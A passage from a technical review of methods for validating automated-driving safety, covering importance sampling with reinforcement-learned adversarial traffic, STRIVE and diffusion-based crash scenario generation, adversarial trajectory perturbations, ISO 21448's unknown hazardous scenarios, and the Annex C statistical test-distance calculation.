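The 2023 study replaces part of those rules with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. Feng and colleagues first trained the network on an easier task, causing as many crashes as possible. The network controlled the eight vehicles closest to the car on a three-lane motorway. Ten times a second, it could select one of 33 manoeuvres for each vehicle: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 accelerations between −4 and +2 m/s². The reward was 20 for a crash and 0 otherwise.

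Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on this task. Almost every run ended without a crash, so the network had hardly anything to learn from. When a crash happened, the algorithm credited every decision in the run, including the many that had nothing to do with the crash.

"Dense" learning discards the moments when no action by the surrounding vehicles would change the chance of a crash. In practice, a simpler formula identifies the critical moments by estimating whether a crash is possible within about a second. The algorithm then connects the remaining moments as if they were consecutive. In one of the crashes that the network learned to cause, a vehicle cut in and made the car brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changed lanes and trapped it. Dense learning removes the 28 uneventful steps in between, so the reward for the crash is also credited to the decision to cut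 in.

Discarding uncritical moments removed 99.3% of the steps, and the network learned to cause crashes. Feng and colleagues prove that discarding these moments leaves the average learning signal unchanged. If the signal also varies about as much at critical moments as at others, its variance falls in proportion to the share of steps kept, here to about 0.7% of its original value. That assumption is plausible early in training, when the network's outputs are still almost random.

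Measuring a crash rate needs a different reward, because a network that only causes crashes may produce very improbable ones. For this task the network has a single output, the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre. A formula selects the vehicle and the manoeuvre, and the rest of the traffic drives normally. The reward for a run is:

r(x) = −I(x) · W(x) · W_b(x)

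I(x) is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. W is the run's weight in the traffic that the network is learning to create, and W_b is its weight in the traffic that supplied the training data. Maximising this reward minimises the variance of the estimated crash rate.

If the network collects its own training data, it can increase this reward by avoiding crashes with large weights, because every crash lowers the reward and those lower it most. These crashes then disappear from the data, and the estimated crash rate comes out too low, as happened when Feng and colleagues tested this. They therefore collected the training data with a fixed rule that makes the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

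### Crash rates in simulation and on test tracks

Feng and colleagues built their model of ordinary motorway traffic from two large collections of driving data at the University of Michigan. The driving model AV-I crashed in 0.32% of runs in the dangerous traffic, compared with 0.000016% in ordinary traffic. The two rates agreed after weighting, so the average crash had a weight of about 0.00005. The same dangerous traffic also worked, without retraining, for a second driving model, AV-II.

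They then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on a 4-kilometre motorway loop at the American Center for Mobility and on the urban streets of Mcity, the university's test track. A computer simulated the surrounding traffic and sent the position of each virtual vehicle to the car by radio, so collisions with these vehicles were harmless.

| Test | Runs needed in ordinary traffic | Runs needed in dangerous traffic | Speed-up |
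|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated motorway, 2 lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated motorway, 3 lanes, 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 |
| Simulated motorway, 3 lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, Mcity | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The reported speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times come from two kinds of experiment. With the detailed traffic model, the track tests would still have taken about 10,000 laps, too many for a university group, so the researchers used simpler formulas for following and changing lanes. The speed-ups of more than 100,000 times apply only to this simplified traffic, and a factor of one or two thousand is a better guide to what the method achieves. None of these factors includes the computation needed to train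 the network, which ran on 500 processor cores, though a developer can spread that computation over several versions of a car.

Feng and colleagues checked the simulated motorway result by brute force, with 234 million runs in ordinary traffic. At the measured rate, those runs contain only about 37 crashes, compared with about 10,000 in the dangerous traffic. That is enough to roughly confirm the overall rate, but it is weaker evidence for the rates of each type of crash, which they also compared, because some types can have occurred only a few times in ordinary traffic.

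### How far the crash rate can be trusted

Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that their estimate has the same average as one from simulated ordinary traffic. The estimate can still be wrong for real roads if the simulation differs from them. For example, if the traffic model makes sharp cut-ins half as frequent as they are on real roads, every crash after a cut-in gets half the weight it should, and running more simulations does not correct the error.

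Researchers can check a traffic model by comparing its crashes with police records. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* reports 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres in a simulated roundabout and 1.21 in the real one. A follow-up from the Michigan group, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports 2.93 crashes per million miles in simulation and 3.00 in reality.

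The second match is weaker evidence than it looks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in the companion paper on the method, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, that each simulated driver sometimes overlooks one of the six nearest vehicles. They adjust how often drivers make this error until the simulated crashes match the statistics, so a close match is expected.

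The statistics also describe people driving among people, so they hardly cover some situations that an automated car can create. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which presents the group's traffic simulator, describes one involving Autoware. After a vehicle cut in, the automated car braked to a complete stop, then set off again so slowly that the vehicle behind ran into it. How often this would happen in reality depends on how human drivers react to a hesitant automated car, and a model can match the overall crash rate and still get those reactions wrong.

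The list of manoeuvres also limits the method. In the 2023 motorway tests, a vehicle can accelerate, brake or change lanes, and every lane change takes exactly one second. It cannot swerve halfway into a lane and back, or slide along at an angle like the towed pickup that Waymo's cars hit. Importance sampling can correct the frequency of a manoeuvre but cannot add one that has zero probability in the traffic model. Feng and colleagues varied only the road layout and the moving vehicles, and they name weather as a possible extension.

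The method also has to identify which moments are dangerous before it can make them more frequent. In the 2026 version, the software calculates the chance of a crash using a model of human driving in place of the car under test. If the car fails where a human driver would be safe, the software does not identify those moments as dangerous and leaves them at their ordinary frequency. A crash there has a weight near 1, as did crashes from the unknown flaw in the worked example. This is a particular concern for trained components, which can fail in situations that people find easy.

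### Estimating a rate and finding failures

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. A search can produce a thousand crashes without showing whether they would happen daily or once a century. Even when an estimate of the crash rate is within the 30% margin, it can miss a defect that developers would want to fix. If the defect causes 1% of all crashes, leaving those crashes out changes the estimate by far less than the margin.

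Delecki, who led the work on stress testing in simulated rain, later co-wrote *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024), which adapts importance sampling to the current state of the system. On four test systems, this method estimated failure probabilities more accurately than plain simulation and earlier forms of importance sampling.

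The Michigan group says its newer work, TeraSim, does both tasks and uncovers "unknown unsafe" events. TeraSim defines each hazard in advance by a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a driver may fail to brake for a vehicle less than 20 metres ahead that is travelling at least 5 m/s slower. This trigger starts a mistake by a simulated driver, so it is not a triggering condition in the sense of ISO 21448. The hazards are therefore known, but the car's response to a combination of them may not be.

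Liu and colleagues describe three problems they found in Autoware.Universe, a newer version of the software, by letting it drive laps of a simulated Mcity.

- In a small roundabout, another vehicle entered slightly too far into Autoware's path. Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other.
- Autoware had priority in a roundabout and did not slow down for aggressive drivers who were about to enter. It reacted only once they were in its path, which led to several crashes.
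- While turning left on a green light, Autoware stopped in the middle of the junction for a car that was facing a red light. Its prediction module ignores traffic lights and expected that car to keep going.

The stuck-car scenario left area 3 (unknown hazardous) because the researchers reported it and the developers fixed it. Autoware's manual already listed the failure to account for traffic lights as a known limitation, so that failure belonged in area 2. In both cases the car stopped without crashing, so neither would appear in a crash rate, and someone had to notice them in the simulated runs. The method can find unknown combinations of known elements, but not a condition that the simulator leaves out.

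The measured rate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Sun and colleagues had reported 4.16 a year earlier, about 2,000 times the human rate, but most of the drop in this ratio comes from a higher figure for human drivers (3.00 crashes per million miles instead of 1.86). A car that crashes this often hardly needs importance sampling, because plain simulation would produce 30 crashes in about 10,000 miles. Importance sampling becomes necessary when the car crashes about as rarely as people do, and by then the rare failures that the method can miss make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

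### Adding perception errors

All these crash rates assume perfect perception. In the 2023 track tests, the car received the positions of the other vehicles by radio. The researchers also drew virtual vehicles into its camera images, but the car did not need to recognise them. In the 2025 and 2026 tests of Autoware.Universe, the software likewise received the true positions of all objects. Liu and colleagues define their subject, "behavioral safety", as how a car behaves in traffic when its system is functionally sufficient and free of errors. They argue that SOTIF neglects such interactions. This is overstated, because ISO 21448 also covers weaknesses in prediction and planning. Their definition leaves out most of the perception problems that the standard addresses.

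Leaving out perception matters more as the rest of the car improves. Suppose perception misses the other vehicle in 5% of sharp cut-ins, and each miss leads to a crash. If the planner crashes in 20% of cut-ins with perfect perception, the true crash rate is 24%, which is not much worse. If a better planner crashes in only 0.1% of them, the true rate is 5.1%, about 50 times the rate measured in the test.

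Part II includes a small test with real perception. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 faced a dummy vehicle turning left across its path and a dummy child crossing away from a crosswalk, with five test cases for each, and passed all ten. This is encouraging, but ten passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, and the study was designed for daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather, not for low sun or fog.

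A more systematic approach is to add errors to the true object list, as Warner and colleagues did for the truck planner. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers used models of perception errors to estimate how often automatic emergency braking fails. They argued that realistic images may be unnecessary if the simulated errors have the right characteristics and probabilities.

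Importance sampling could then treat a missed vehicle like a dangerous manoeuvre. If perception really misses a vehicle once in 1,000 cut-ins and the simulation makes this happen once in ten, each resulting crash gets an additional factor of 0.01 in its weight. The difficulty is finding the true probability of a miss in each situation, and several recent studies suggest that an overall miss rate would be a poor substitute:

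- In simulated motorway driving, *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found collisions in 27.3% of runs when the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object, much as Uber's software did after each change of class.
- Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, found that 65% to 93% of perception errors in two public datasets were below their thresholds for a critical error.
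- *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) found that, at high speed, the same probability of a perception failure did more harm on the open road than at a junction. At low speed it was the other way round.

An error model must therefore specify how long an error lasts, which object it affects and where it happens. This information does not exist for a triggering condition that nobody has identified.

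The alternative is to generate sensor data and let the car's perception make its own mistakes. *TeraSim-World* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) takes a step towards this by combining TeraSim's dangerous traffic with street views of real places and a video generator from NVIDIA's Cosmos family. Liu and colleagues also suggest Cosmos for including perception in their test. The crash rate would then depend on how realistically the generator renders glare, spray and fog, as well as on the traffic model. Importance sampling can't correct for unrealistic images, because its weights only account for how often something happens.

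## Crash scenarios generated with learned models of traffic

A neural network trained on recorded traffic can generate a much wider range of motion than the fixed list of manoeuvres used by the simulated drivers in the Michigan group's tests. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) uses such a network to search for crashes. Its method, STRIVE, starts from a recorded scene and changes how the other vehicles move until the planner under test crashes. It then looks for a manoeuvre that would have avoided the crash, and discards the scenario if it finds none. The planner includes prediction but receives the true position of every vehicle, so STRIVE does not test perception.

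### How STRIVE constructs a crash

The traffic model is a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that describes each possible continuation of a scene with a short list of numbers. It receives two seconds of past motion, X, and a map, M. For each vehicle i, it calculates a probability distribution over 32 numbers, zᵢ, which represent what the driver might do next. The farther these numbers are from the centre of the distribution, the rarer the behaviour. The decoder, a second part of the network, converts them into six seconds of motion for all vehicles together. Its output passes through a simple formula for how a car steers, so every vehicle moves like a car. The model therefore can't generate motion like that of the towed pickup that Waymo's cars hit.

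STRIVE treats the planner as a black box, so it cannot calculate directly how the planner's path would respond to a change in traffic. It therefore adds an imitation of the planner to the traffic model and adjusts the imitation's numbers, z_plan, until its path Ŷ matches the planner's real path Y:

minimise over z_plan: ‖Ŷ − Y‖² − α · log p(z_plan | X, M)

The second term, with a small constant α, keeps the imitation's behaviour plausible. Meanwhile, STRIVE adjusts the numbers Z of all the other vehicles:

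minimise over Z: L_adv + L_prior + L_init + L_coll

L_init penalises departures from the recorded scene, and L_coll penalises vehicles that hit one another or leave the road. L_adv draws the traffic towards the planner's car:

L_adv = Σᵢ Σₜ δᵢₜ · ‖yᵢₜ − ŷₜ‖²

δᵢₜ = e^(−‖yᵢₜ − ŷₜ‖) / Σⱼ Σₛ e^(−‖yⱼₛ − ŷₛ‖)

Here yᵢₜ is the position of vehicle i at time t, and ŷₜ is the imitated position of the planner's car. The weights δ add up to 1 and are largest for the vehicle and time at which the two positions are closest. If one vehicle is 3 metres away and another is 8, the nearer one gets 99% of the weight. The optimisation therefore determines which vehicle becomes the attacker, so nobody has to choose one in advance.

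L_prior penalises improbable behaviour by the N other vehicles:

L_prior = −(1/N) · Σᵢ γᵢ · log p(zᵢ | X, M), with γᵢ = 1 − Σₜ δᵢₜ

For the likely attacker, γ is close to 0, which nearly removes the penalty. In practice, Rempe and colleagues used weights from 0.005 for the attacker to 1 for uninvolved vehicles, so the learned model constrains uninvolved vehicles up to 200 times more strongly. The recordings contain no collisions, so a large penalty on the attacker made crashes hard to produce. The attacker still moves like a car, but it may do something that no recorded driver did.

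After a crash, a second optimisation changes only the planner's path to find a plausible one without collisions, keeping the other vehicles as close as possible to their paths. It covers eight seconds instead of six, so a path that only postpones the crash does not count.

### Using the crashes to improve a planner

Rempe and colleagues tested two planners on scenes from the nuScenes dataset. One planner replays the recorded human driver's path and cannot react. The other uses written rules to follow lanes and replans five times a second. A filter reduced 1,200 eight-second sequences to fewer than 500 in which another vehicle could plausibly reach the planner's car.

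| Planner | Crashes in the recorded scenes | Crashes after STRIVE's changes | Share of these crashes with a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 1.2% | 27.4% | 86.8% |
| Replay | 0% | 43.7% | 82.4% |

For the rule-based planner, this is at most about 120 solvable crashes. The researchers used such crashes to adjust the planner's settings, such as its maximum speed, and then tested it on held-out scenes.

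| Scenes used to adjust the settings | Crashes in ordinary scenes | Crashes in generated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 4.6% | 68.6% |
| Ordinary and generated | 6.0% | 51.4% |
| Ordinary and generated, with separate settings for each | 4.6% | 54.3% |

With a single group of settings, the planner avoided a quarter of the crashes in generated scenes but drove worse in ordinary ones. These settings would reduce crashes overall only if situations like the generated ones made up more than 7.5% of driving (1.4 / (1.4 + 17.2)). Such situations are far rarer than that. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* that safety-critical interactions make up less than 0.03% of driving time.

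The planner avoids the trade-off by using two groups of settings. A small network observes the last two seconds of traffic and switches to the second group when the situation looks dangerous. Most head-on crashes and crashes from behind remained because the planner could not change lanes under any settings. The researchers already knew about this limitation, so finding it again was a good check of the method.

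### Small changes that mislead a prediction network

While STRIVE's attacking vehicles actually get in the automated car's way, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) studied vehicles that only appear about to do so, in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*. The researchers made small changes to a vehicle's past track, chosen to make its predicted path as wrong as possible. No position could move by more than 1 metre, which keeps a centred car in its lane, and speeds and accelerations had to stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's average.

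Across ten combinations of prediction models and datasets, the attacks raised the average displacement error by 167% and the error at the final position by 150%. In 62.2% of the attacks, the predicted path deviated by more than half a lane width on average. Misleading the network for longer was harder. On one dataset, 53.6% of the attacks on a single prediction caused a deviation of more than half a lane width, but only 22% did when the effect had to last three seconds.

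In one simulated case, a vehicle drove straight on beside the automated car, wavering by up to half a metre. The network predicted a lane change, and the planner's rules then required braking at 12 m/s², harder than most cars can brake on a dry road. Such braking could cause a rear-end collision even though nobody had done anything dangerous. Retraining the network on randomly altered tracks and smoothing its input halved the braking in this case. Overall, this remedy reduced the error under attack by 26% but raised it for ordinary tracks by 11%.

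*AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) used a model of vehicle dynamics to make the altered tracks more realistic. The attack still raised prediction errors by more than 50%, and in simulation it could make an automated car leave the road or hit other vehicles.

ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks, but an unsteady driver or a noisy sensor could by chance produce a track like one altered in an attack. On one dataset, altering tracks by at most 20 centimetres raised the average error by 86%. Nobody knows how often harmful tracks arise by chance. Zhang and colleagues built a detector for unsteady acceleration that recognised 88% of the altered tracks. It also flagged 27% of the ordinary tracks, so unsteady acceleration is not confined to attacks.

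### Diffusion models and rendered video

Many newer generators use diffusion, which starts from random motion and removes the noise in steps. At each step, the software can adjust a chosen vehicle's motion towards a goal. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) does this to produce cut-ins and sudden braking without retraining the traffic model for each goal. The many steps take time and their errors add up, so *RiskFlow* (2026) generates the motion in a single step.

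Researchers now turn the generated motion into video to test end-to-end driving systems, which are trained as a whole to turn camera images into a planned path. In *Challenger*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) generated aggressive manoeuvres, such as cut-ins and tailgating, and rendered them as video from six cameras. They then measured how often the paths planned by four published systems led to a collision within three seconds.

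| System | Recorded video | Ordinary scenes, rendered | Aggressive scenes, rendered |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% |

The rendering alone raised the rates only slightly, so most of the increase comes from the other driver's behaviour. But this test is open-loop, meaning the scene plays on regardless of what the system plans. The closed-loop benchmark NeuroNCAP puts a vehicle on a collision course, and the system's steering and braking change what its cameras record next.

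Seyam and colleagues, from the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz, used NeuroNCAP to test scenes aimed at one system. Searching for crashes with rendered video would have taken about 4,300 hours on a graphics processor, so they copied the system's planner and added a small network that supplies it with positions instead of image features. Searching with this copy took about 30 hours, and they rendered only the 50 scenes they kept. They then trained the real system's planner on those scenes, each paired with a safe escape.

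| Additional training scenes | SparseDrive, collisions | DiffusionDrive, collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| 50 with scripted attackers | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| 50 aimed at the other system | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| 50 aimed at the same system | 12.2% | 19.2% |

The two systems had different weaknesses. The search against DiffusionDrive produced mostly cut-ins and almost no head-on threats, while the search against SparseDrive produced both. Before the extra training, DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions, so its main weakness was in planning. That figure uses a lenient threshold, counting a vehicle as detected if the system found it in at least half of the observations, but a threshold of 70% still gives 89.3%.

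Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) report a less uniform result in *CriticalScenes*. They inserted vehicles on a collision course into reconstructed street scenes and trained two systems on 100 of the resulting scenarios. SparseDrive's collision rate on NeuroNCAP fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, but UniAD's fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%, although in open-loop tests on similar scenes UniAD's distance from the recommended escape path after three seconds had shrunk from 16.8 to 2.0 metres. Following a recommended path closely in a fixed scene therefore appears to be poor evidence that a system will avoid the crash when it drives.

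The improvement for SparseDrive may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the version of the trained network that did best in closed-loop driving. The two teams also measured different starting rates for SparseDrive on the same benchmark, 52.7% and 28.0%. This gap is as large as the improvement, so only comparisons within each study mean much. All these systems are research models, and the results do not transfer directly to a commercial robotaxi.

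### Implausible and unavoidable crashes

Given enough freedom, other drivers can crash into even a car that drives well. A search that rewards crashes could therefore produce endless crashes from which developers learn nothing. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) comes close to this situation. A small language model wrote scenarios in which two vehicles manoeuvre around the tested car on a simulated motorway, and a more capable model revised the strategy whenever progress stalled. Collisions occurred in 90.8% of the scenarios. The more capable model seems to have contributed little to this figure, since the small model's unguided scenarios had a slightly higher crash rate.

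Many of these crashes may have been unavoidable. Ghazal and colleagues count a crash as avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds, the car had 5 metres of free space to one side or enough clear road ahead to stop. By this rule, 39.8% of the crashes were avoidable at a target speed of 60 mph (97 km/h) and 80.3% at 48 mph (77 km/h). Part of the difference comes from the rule itself, because the car needs 57 metres to stop at the higher speed and 37 metres at the lower one. The researchers did not measure how closely the attackers' motion resembles recorded traffic.

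Learned traffic models are meant to keep the motion plausible, and solvability filters are meant to remove crashes that could not have been avoided. Rempe and colleagues tested the effect of the traffic model by comparing STRIVE with a search that has no traffic model and controls a single attacker, using the scenes in which both methods caused a crash. With the traffic model, the share of crashes with a solution rose from 73.4% to 83.5%, and the attacker's average acceleration fell from 2.00 to 0.98 m/s². The attacker still left the drivable area in 10.8% of cases, down from 16.5%.

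Other studies measure realism by comparing distributions. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) compares generated and recorded accelerations using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the values in one set would have to shift, on average, to match the other. If every generated acceleration were 0.5 m/s² too high, the distance would be 0.5 m/s². This measure reveals jerky or sluggish traffic, but it can miss implausible behaviour, because a driver who drifts gently into oncoming traffic has ordinary accelerations and a single attacker hardly changes an average over ten vehicles.

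Solvability filters differ mainly in how much information the escaping car is given. STRIVE's second optimisation uses the attacker's whole future path, so the escape may begin before any driver could have noticed the danger, and some of its "solvable" crashes are not solvable in practice. Seyam and colleagues use a stricter filter, in which the escape begins after a one-second delay and must clear the attacker by 4 metres. They rejected 15% of the attacks. Xu and colleagues keep a scene only if the recorded human path remains safe, which guarantees a solution but excludes every scene in which the car would have to take a different path.

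Filters can also discard solvable scenarios. In *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), a scenario counts as unsolvable if an expert driving program fails it, even if a better driver could manage it. *FREA* (2024) and *SaFeR* (2026) estimate the set of situations from which the car can still avoid a collision. *SaFeR* notes that an estimate based on a fixed driving policy covers only part of this set. The solvable scenarios lost this way are the hardest ones, which a developer would most like to keep.

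An earlier mistake, such as following the icy truck too closely, can also make a crash unavoidable. STRIVE leaves the first two seconds of each scene unchanged, so if the car is already too close by then, the filter discards the scenario and the evidence of the mistake. STRIVE also ignores attackers behind the car, and Theocharous and colleagues exclude rear-end configurations. These exclusions remove many crashes that are purely the other driver's fault, but they also remove cases like the one in which Autoware's hesitation led to a rear-end collision.

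The reply answers the concern about physically odd or unavoidable crashes, but it does not show that the remaining crashes are likely enough to matter. Importance weights could in principle supply that probability, but STRIVE's crashes are poorly suited to this because the method nearly removes the probability term for the attacker. Seyam and colleagues' success on NeuroNCAP is better evidence that generated scenes are useful, since other researchers designed that benchmark. However, NeuroNCAP's scenarios also put vehicles on a collision course, so the benchmark cannot measure how much safer a system would be in ordinary traffic.

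### Whether a generated crash counts as a discovered unknown

On a literal reading of ISO 21448, a scenario is in area 3 (unknown hazardous) before the search and moves to area 2 (known hazardous) when somebody examines it. But this reading makes it very easy for a scenario to count as a discovery. Ghazal and colleagues report about 404 distinct failures per run, and two failures count as distinct if one vehicle has a different position or speed range at one step. A developer who fixes the car's response to cut-ins might resolve hundreds of them at once.

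Counting newly found weaknesses is more informative. STRIVE's main finding, the inability to change lanes, was already known. DiffusionDrive's particular trouble with cut-ins is a better candidate for a new weakness, because the kind of attack was not specified in advance. The result still has to be checked on the real system, because DiffusionDrive crashed in only 26 of the 50 scenes aimed at it, and SparseDrive in 32 of its 50.

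In *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) instead treat a scenario as known if it comes from real observations, an existing database or an expert's design, and as unknown otherwise. They acknowledge that the standard gives no objective way to separate the two. Under their definition, a search that starts from a known scene can produce either known or unknown scenarios.

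Their review covers 159 papers published before 2023, selected from 892. They derive two requirements from the standard: the scenarios have to cover the whole ODD and foreseeable misuse, and they have to help reduce the set of unknown hazardous scenarios. To check the first, they divide a scene into five levels:

- the course and surface of the road
- road equipment, such as markings and traffic lights
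- temporary changes, such as construction sites
- road users and other moving objects
- weather

Most of the effort went into road users. Methods that optimise for danger focused almost exclusively on them, as did many methods based on recorded data. Methods that combine scene elements systematically or rely on experts covered the five levels more evenly. But none of the automated methods covered everything that probably matters on real roads, and the missing elements included gravel, snow, yellow lane markings, motorbikes and a broken bulb in a traffic light.

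Birkemeyer and colleagues conclude that existing methods do not meet the standard's requirements, partly because they take the first requirement to mean covering the real world when driving is fully automated. They call this infeasible but accept that a limited ODD can be covered. Their more practical criticism is that methods good at finding dangerous scenarios tend to explore little, while methods that explore widely do not search for dangerous scenarios in particular. They recommend combining the two kinds of method.

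Later work by Seyam and colleagues starts from recorded scenes, optimises for crashes and sorts the attacks by approach angle and timing into a grid of 25 cells, which forces the search to try different kinds of attack. Language models can also vary parts of a scene that earlier methods neglected. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) uses models that run on a laptop to write scenarios from a description of a system and its surroundings. A second model critiques each scenario, a simulator runs it, and the software groups the results to identify triggering conditions and links them to the relevant clauses of ISO 21448. The framework is for autonomous systems in general, and its scenarios arrange obstacles, waypoints and goals, so its value for road traffic is still uncertain.

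World models could add snow or gravel to a generated crash, but the crash searches described here still change little except how vehicles move. STRIVE, Theocharous and colleagues, and Seyam and colleagues all exclude pedestrians and cyclists as attackers, so none of them would have generated the crossing in Tempe.

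## The emergency braking example: how much driving shows that unknown risks are small

ISO 21448 requires evidence of how much risk remains on the road, which a search like STRIVE's does not measure. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. Annex C of the standard works through such a test for one hazardous behaviour, false activation of automatic emergency braking. The car brakes hard although nothing is in the way, and the vehicle behind may run into it.

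### From an accepted rate to a test distance

The calculation starts with an acceptance criterion, the level of residual risk that is not considered unreasonable. ISO 21448 lists several principles for choosing one. A new system may have to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, or prevent more harm than it causes. Its developers may have to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable, or keep it small compared with the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die.

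In the Annex C example, the system may brake needlessly no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions, a rate taken from traffic statistics. If drivers in a country cover 600 billion kilometres a year and have 600,000 rear-end collisions, the limit is one needless braking per million kilometres. Developers can add a safety factor to make the limit stricter.

Betschinske and colleagues note that this benchmark is too strict because most needless brakings do not end in a collision, and too lenient because emergency braking fails to prevent many of the collisions it is meant to prevent. A system that only just meets the benchmark still reduces collisions overall if the share of these collisions it prevents is larger than the share of its needless brakings that cause one.

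The next step turns the accepted rate A into a validation target, here a distance τ that the test cars must drive without a single needless braking. If such events happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. A system whose true rate is exactly A then completes the distance without an event with probability

P(no event) = e^(−Aτ)

The developers choose a small probability α with which such a borderline system may pass by luck. Setting e^(−Aτ) equal to α gives

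τ = −ln(α) / A

If A is one event per million kilometres and α is 0.05, τ is 3.0 million kilometres. Thirty test cars averaging 60 km/h for eight hours a day would cover that distance in about seven months.

Here α is the significance level, and the confidence is 1 − α, or 95%. ISO 21448 uses α for the confidence, so its version of the formula contains ln(1 − α).

ISO 21448 leaves the choice of confidence level to the developer. Its own example uses 67%, according to Betschinske and colleagues. At that level, 1.1 million kilometres of driving are enough, but a borderline system passes one time in three. Requiring 99% confidence raises the distance about fourfold, to 4.6 million kilometres.

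### What a pass means

The test limits how often a bad system passes, but many good systems fail it, and a pass does not show how good a system is.

| True rate of needless braking | Chance of 3 million km without an event |
|---|---|
| 1 per million km (the limit) | 5% |
| 1 per 2 million km | 22% |
| 1 per 10 million km | 74% |
| 1 per 30 million km | 90% |

A system twice as good as required thus fails the test about four times out of five. To be fairly confident of passing, developers need a system about thirty times better than the limit. They can plan in advance to allow one event, but they must then drive 4.7 million kilometres, or 6.3 million to allow two.

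A team cannot wait for an event and then switch to the longer test. Suppose it plans to drive 3 million kilometres without an event, but has one and continues to 4.7 million in the hope of avoiding another. This approach raises a borderline system's overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Restarting the test also raises the chance. If a team responds to each failure with an ineffective software change and starts again, a borderline system has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

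The assumption that events are independent is also doubtful for trained perception. A network that mistakes a particular road sign for a vehicle may do so every time the car passes it. Driving three million kilometres on the same 50-kilometre stretch of motorway would test that stretch 60,000 times without testing how the network handles a confusing sign elsewhere. Betschinske and colleagues therefore stress that the formula holds only if the test routes cover the situations that customers will encounter, which the developers have to argue separately.

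Within these limits, the test is useful for area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios, because it counts every needless braking, whatever the cause, and so does not require a list of triggering conditions. But it covers only the hazardous behaviour that the developers chose to count, so failures to brake need a separate test.

### Dividing by the chances of harm

Annex C also contains a way to shorten the distance. Most needless brakings are harmless, so if the acceptance criterion limits injuries, the system can brake needlessly much more often than people may get hurt. The standard writes the accepted rate of harm as a product:

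A = R · P(exposure) · P(loss of control) · P(injury)

R is the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour. The three probabilities are that someone is in a position to be hurt, that nobody then averts the collision, and that the collision causes an injury of the relevant severity.

Suppose another vehicle is following closely in 10% of needless brakings, its driver cannot avoid a collision in 25% of those cases, and 40% of the collisions injure someone. One needless braking in a hundred then causes an injury. If the accepted rate is one injury per million kilometres, the accepted rate of needless braking, R, is one per 10,000 kilometres. The distance that must be driven without an event then drops from 3 million kilometres to 30,000.

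Putze and colleagues make three objections to this calculation. One is that its notation makes the chance of an injury depend only on the loss of control, when it should depend on everything that came before, including what the car did and who was behind it. For example, needlessly braking to a stop in front of a truck at 80 km/h has different consequences from a brief jerk in a traffic jam, even if the driver behind can't react in time in either case.

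They also object that the formula covers only one hazardous behaviour. An automated car can cause a rear-end injury by braking needlessly or by cutting in too closely. If developers allow each behaviour the full accepted rate, the total can be twice what they meant to accept.

Their most serious objection is that Annex C assumes the three chances are known from field data and don't depend on the system. Suppose the system in the example brakes needlessly mostly in dense traffic, where a vehicle is following closely half of the time. One needless braking in twenty then causes an injury, and a system at the permitted rate injures someone every 200,000 kilometres, five times as often as accepted. The standard's main text is stricter on a related point. Reichenbächer and colleagues report that it requires developers who rely on a scenario being rare to account for any statistical link between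 that scenario and the triggering condition.

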